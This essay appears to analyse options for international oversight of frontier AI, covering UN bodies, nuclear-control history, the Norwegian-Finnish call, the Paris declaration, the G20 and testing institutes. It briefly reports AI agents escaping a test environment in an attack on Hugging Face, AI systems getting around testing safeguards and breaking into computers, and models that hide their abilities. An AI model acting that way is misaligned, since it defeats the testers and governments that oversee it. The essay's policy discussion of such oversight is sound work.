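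Only the Security Council can bind a state that does not want to take part. In 2004 it ordered every country to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. All five permanent members supported the order, which required little of them. The Council could similarly order every country to punish the theft of model weights. It would first have to determine that there is a threat to international peace, and France began to make that case at the Council's meeting on 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI falls within the Council's purview because it gives more people access to dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. That argument could support an order aimed at terrorists, but an order to open American or Chinese laboratories would be vetoed.

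Using an existing agency would save the years it takes to found a new one. The IAEA got most of its inspection work this way, when states gave it the job in a separate treaty. Some agencies can also make rules without waiting for every parliament to approve them. Changes to the World Health Organization's regulations bind each member that does not opt out in time, although the United States did opt out of the latest changes in 2025.

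The obvious candidate for AI is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms standards, but its work on AI is mostly about access. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a commission that the ITU helped launch in July to expand access, build trust and narrow digital divides. Its 40 or so members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE, but nobody from civil society or universities. The ITU would have to prevent these companies from influencing any inspectorate.

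Willing states can avoid all these obstacles by starting on their own. The Financial Action Task Force began in 1989 without a treaty or a UN vote, and in 2005 the Security Council strongly urged every country to follow its standards. An AI group could grow in the same way, but the task force waited 16 years for UN recognition. Until an AI group was recognized, countries outside the group would have to live with rules they had no part in writing.

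### The Baruch Plan

The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to plan the control of atomic energy. The United States was then the only country with nuclear weapons. On 14 June its delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant able to make material for a bomb. Its inspectors could go anywhere to look for secret work. Violators would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to avoid it. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

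Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months and discuss controls afterwards, and the veto would remain. Each government wanted the other to take the risk first. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

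The commission endorsed the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. Talks continued until 1949, and that August the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

Baruch is partly to blame because he insisted on removing the veto when other American officials thought this was unnecessary. But in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he would probably have rejected a gentler plan too.

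### The weaker agency of 1957

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a much smaller plan to the General Assembly. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to a new agency, which would store it and distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. No country would have to disarm or admit inspectors to its weapons laboratories. By then the Soviet Union and Britain also had the bomb, so no rival would have to accept permanent inferiority under the plan. Soviet officials at first insisted on a ban on nuclear weapons, then joined the negotiations anyway. In October 1956, 81 states approved the founding treaty of the new agency, the IAEA, which came into being on 29 July 1957.

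The IAEA was even weaker than the agency Eisenhower had proposed. Its shared stock of uranium stayed small because the nuclear powers preferred to supply their customers directly. It could inspect only material that it supplied or that governments asked it to inspect. The first uranium it supplied, in 1959, was about three tonnes for a research reactor in Japan.

France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. President John F. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union now had a common interest in stopping other countries from getting these weapons, and they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. It opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. In 1971 the IAEA's board approved the model agreement under which inspectors check all of a country's nuclear material.

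The great powers accepted nuclear controls in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which applied mainly to other countries, after rejecting a 1946 proposal, the Baruch Plan, that would have bound them too. Chinese officials could see a limit on AI training runs as a way to stop China from catching up, much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. A joint American and Chinese effort to keep dangerous models from third countries and terrorists would be closer to the 1968 treaty. It would be easier to agree on, but it would not limit the race between the two countries.

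Rivals have sometimes reached agreement faster when they feared an accident. The Cuban missile crisis ended in October 1962, and by the following August the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on two measures that needed no inspectors: a hotline and a ban on nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space.

The International Atomic Energy Agency opened three years and eight months after Eisenhower proposed it in a speech, and the treaty that gave it a full inspection role took effect more than 16 years after the speech. At that pace, an AI agency that governments first discussed in September 2026 would open in May 2030 and get its full powers around the end of 2042.

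### Why the UN's advisers did not propose an agency

In September 2024, the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body decided against recommending a new AI agency, mainly because nobody had yet made the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and because member states had little appetite for "an expensive new organization". It therefore looked for steps the UN could realistically take within a year, such as a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office in the Secretariat.

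They also doubted the nuclear analogy, because the IAEA's bargain dealt with weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, and they expected AI weapons to be neither. They were less clear about timing. They deferred the question of an agency until the risks become more serious and more concentrated, but also warned that a response may come too late if governments wait for a threat to emerge.

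The report proposes to resolve this through monitoring and a list of possible triggers for a formal process. The triggers include the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. The Hugging Face attack came close to the first two, since the agents escaped their test environment and nobody knew whose they were for four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. A government that opposes creating an agency could reply that the attack stopped and OpenAI identified its agents a week later. The advisory body assigned nobody to rule on such disputes and left member states to decide when to begin the formal process.

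The report had stronger evidence about which countries had been left out. It looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that the G7 countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries belonged to none. This exclusion is the best argument for using the UN, even though the UN is slow.

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact the same month. It included the panel and the dialogue but no agency. The General Assembly created even those two modest bodies only after another 11 months of negotiation.

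### The first Global Dialogue

Governments met for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN had been consulting since January and had received more than 1,500 written submissions. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), which carries the UN's own account of the submissions, reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. An AI inspectorate would therefore be a second priority at best for the governments that have to vote on it.

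Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the meeting, had hoped it would spark "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter, but it did not. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the meeting ended with a call for an inclusive, beneficial and collaborative system of global governance, and participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to implementation. No participant took on an obligation, but the resolution behind the Dialogue had asked only for a summary from the co-chairs, so the Dialogue's critics should not treat this as a failed negotiation.

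The General Assembly does not need unanimity to act. In February it appointed the UN Panel's members over American objections. Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, was right that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible", as Stokel-Walker quotes her saying. She also said that governments today could never build the UN again. But interest in AI is growing fast. In September, 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's annual debate mentioned it, compared with five four years earlier.

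### The Norwegian-Finnish call

The most prominent proposal for a new institution came on 21 September from Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland. The Finnish president's office published the one-page text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It begins with AI's benefits, then cites recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and breaking into real computers. It makes three requests:

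1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

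The wording is cautious. Governments would only explore creating an institution, and the institution would only enable verification, so national regulators might do the checking. The text does not mention penalties or a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text is not binding and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation.

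The duty to convene states is the newest idea. Suppose governments agreed to meet within a week whenever a model could take over an electricity grid without human help. They could warn their power companies and decide together whether the developer should delay the model's release. But somebody would first have to test the model and report the result. At present the developer decides who tests it, so this third request depends on the first.

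Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. Eleven of the countries are European: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The text remains open for others to sign.

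The United States, China, Italy and Poland did not sign, and The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted that Britain, France, Japan and India did not either. American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, so a body made up only of the signatories would have almost no frontier laboratories to check.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, and Stubb told Politico that he would personally prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN. But Stubb wanted to leave open whether the institution would be part of the UN, so that nobody would reject it just for that reason. Enikos.gr, a Greek news site that reported the interview, interpreted this as a reference to Donald Trump's scepticism about the UN.

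Creating the body outside the UN to satisfy the United States may not achieve much, because American officials have objected to global control of AI in any form. China calls the UN the main channel for governing AI and might stay out of a body run by Western countries. If neither power will join at first, the organisers have more to gain from a UN link, which would make the institution more acceptable to China and to the many countries that have not been invited into any Western group.

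Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, has criticised the call, saying that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants governments to enforce existing European law and the laws against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. The time taken to negotiate past treaties supports his point about delay. His remedy would work in Europe and perhaps in the United States, but it would not help Kenya or Singapore find out what a foreign laboratory is building.

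When an interviewer asked what an appeal could change, Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, partly conceded its limits. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) quotes him as replying that Norway has little choice but to use every diplomatic tool it has, because the most advanced research belongs to a few companies in a few countries.

### Paris, the G7 and the G20

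France gathered a second coalition on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory governments. Five of them, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, had already signed the September call, while the other four, Britain, France, Japan and Sierra Leone, had not. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six, omitting Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, so the exact support for the text is unclear.

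Companies also signed the Paris declaration, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agreed to publish the harmless parts of their test results in a standard format. An observatory could use that material, but the declaration proposes only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked enforcement power.

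Støre would like the G7 and the G20 to take up the idea of an institution because they are smaller and more focused than the UN. The G7 includes the United States and its richest allies, and it has founded a lasting body before, the Financial Action Task Force. But it excludes China, and American officials will control its agenda when the United States chairs it in 2027.

The G20 looks more promising, since it includes the United States, China and India, and Britain will chair it in 2027. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to put AI at the forefront of discussions. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that on 12 November the two countries agreed to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other in international forums. The G20 works by consensus,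 so the chair can make a proposal but cannot get it adopted on its own. Britain would do better to propose extending to the other members something the United States and China have already accepted between themselves, such as a channel for reporting incidents.

### The network of testing institutes

Government testers already have an international network. It grew out of a statement that ten countries and the European Union signed in Seoul in 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*. Its founding mission statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, describes it as a forum for technical experts seeking a common understanding of AI risks and how to reduce them. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation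 and Science. The Paris declaration calls on it to help make test results comparable and available to countries in more regions.

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Wyckoff (2025) argues that only networks like this can keep up with AI, and that governments should expand them instead of building a central institution. He has a good case on testing methods. If British testers find a better way to detect a model that hides its abilities, they can share the method with colleagues in Singapore the same day, without a vote.

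A network is much less useful when a government refuses to cooperate. The institutes have no right to enter a foreign laboratory, and the developer's home government can cut off their access, as happened to Britain in September. China is not a member of the network. The network could still write the tests that an international body would later use, and its members could train testers in countries that have none.

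### What can happen in 2027

| Date | Event | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | General Assembly plenary | It could create a body or open treaty talks by vote, but only if states put forward a resolution |
| 1 January 2027 | A new UN Secretary-General takes office | Nothing binding. The Secretary-General can make proposals and bring a threat to peace before the Security Council |
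| May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | Shared priorities for AI governance, without any obligation |
| June 2027 | AI summit, Geneva | A declaration that commits only those who sign it |
| During 2027 | G20 under Britain | Joint statements, or a new body without a treaty, if every member agrees |
| From September 2027 | General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact | Changes to the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue, or a mandate for something stronger |

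The plenary on 15 December is too soon to agree on a new institution. If talks on an observatory began that day and took as long as those on the UN Panel, they would finish in November 2027, during the review of the Compact. At the pace of the cybercrime talks, negotiating a treaty with inspectors would take until the end of 2031, and states would then have to ratify it.

Although the New York dialogue lacks power, supporters of an observatory could use it to find out what other countries want in return for their votes. The resolution that created the dialogue asks the co-chairs of its second meeting to seek common understandings among governments, which will feed into the Compact's review. If all 193 members voted, supporters would need 129 votes for a two-thirds majority. Only 21 countries had backed the September call by the day after its launch, while more than 140 sponsored China's 2024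 resolution on capacity-building. A proposal that combined an observatory with computing time and training for poorer countries would have a much better chance than an observatory alone.

The Geneva summit suits commitments that a smaller group of countries can carry out alone, such as common tests for any model sold in their markets. Countries that did not attend would have no vote on the tests, but their companies' models would have to pass them to be sold there.

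Guterres called for independent oversight of AI five weeks before the end of his final term, when he no longer needed votes for reappointment. His successor will be in a weaker position. The Security Council must recommend a candidate before the General Assembly can appoint one, so a Secretary-General who wants a second term in 2032 will have to avoid a veto by either the United States or China.
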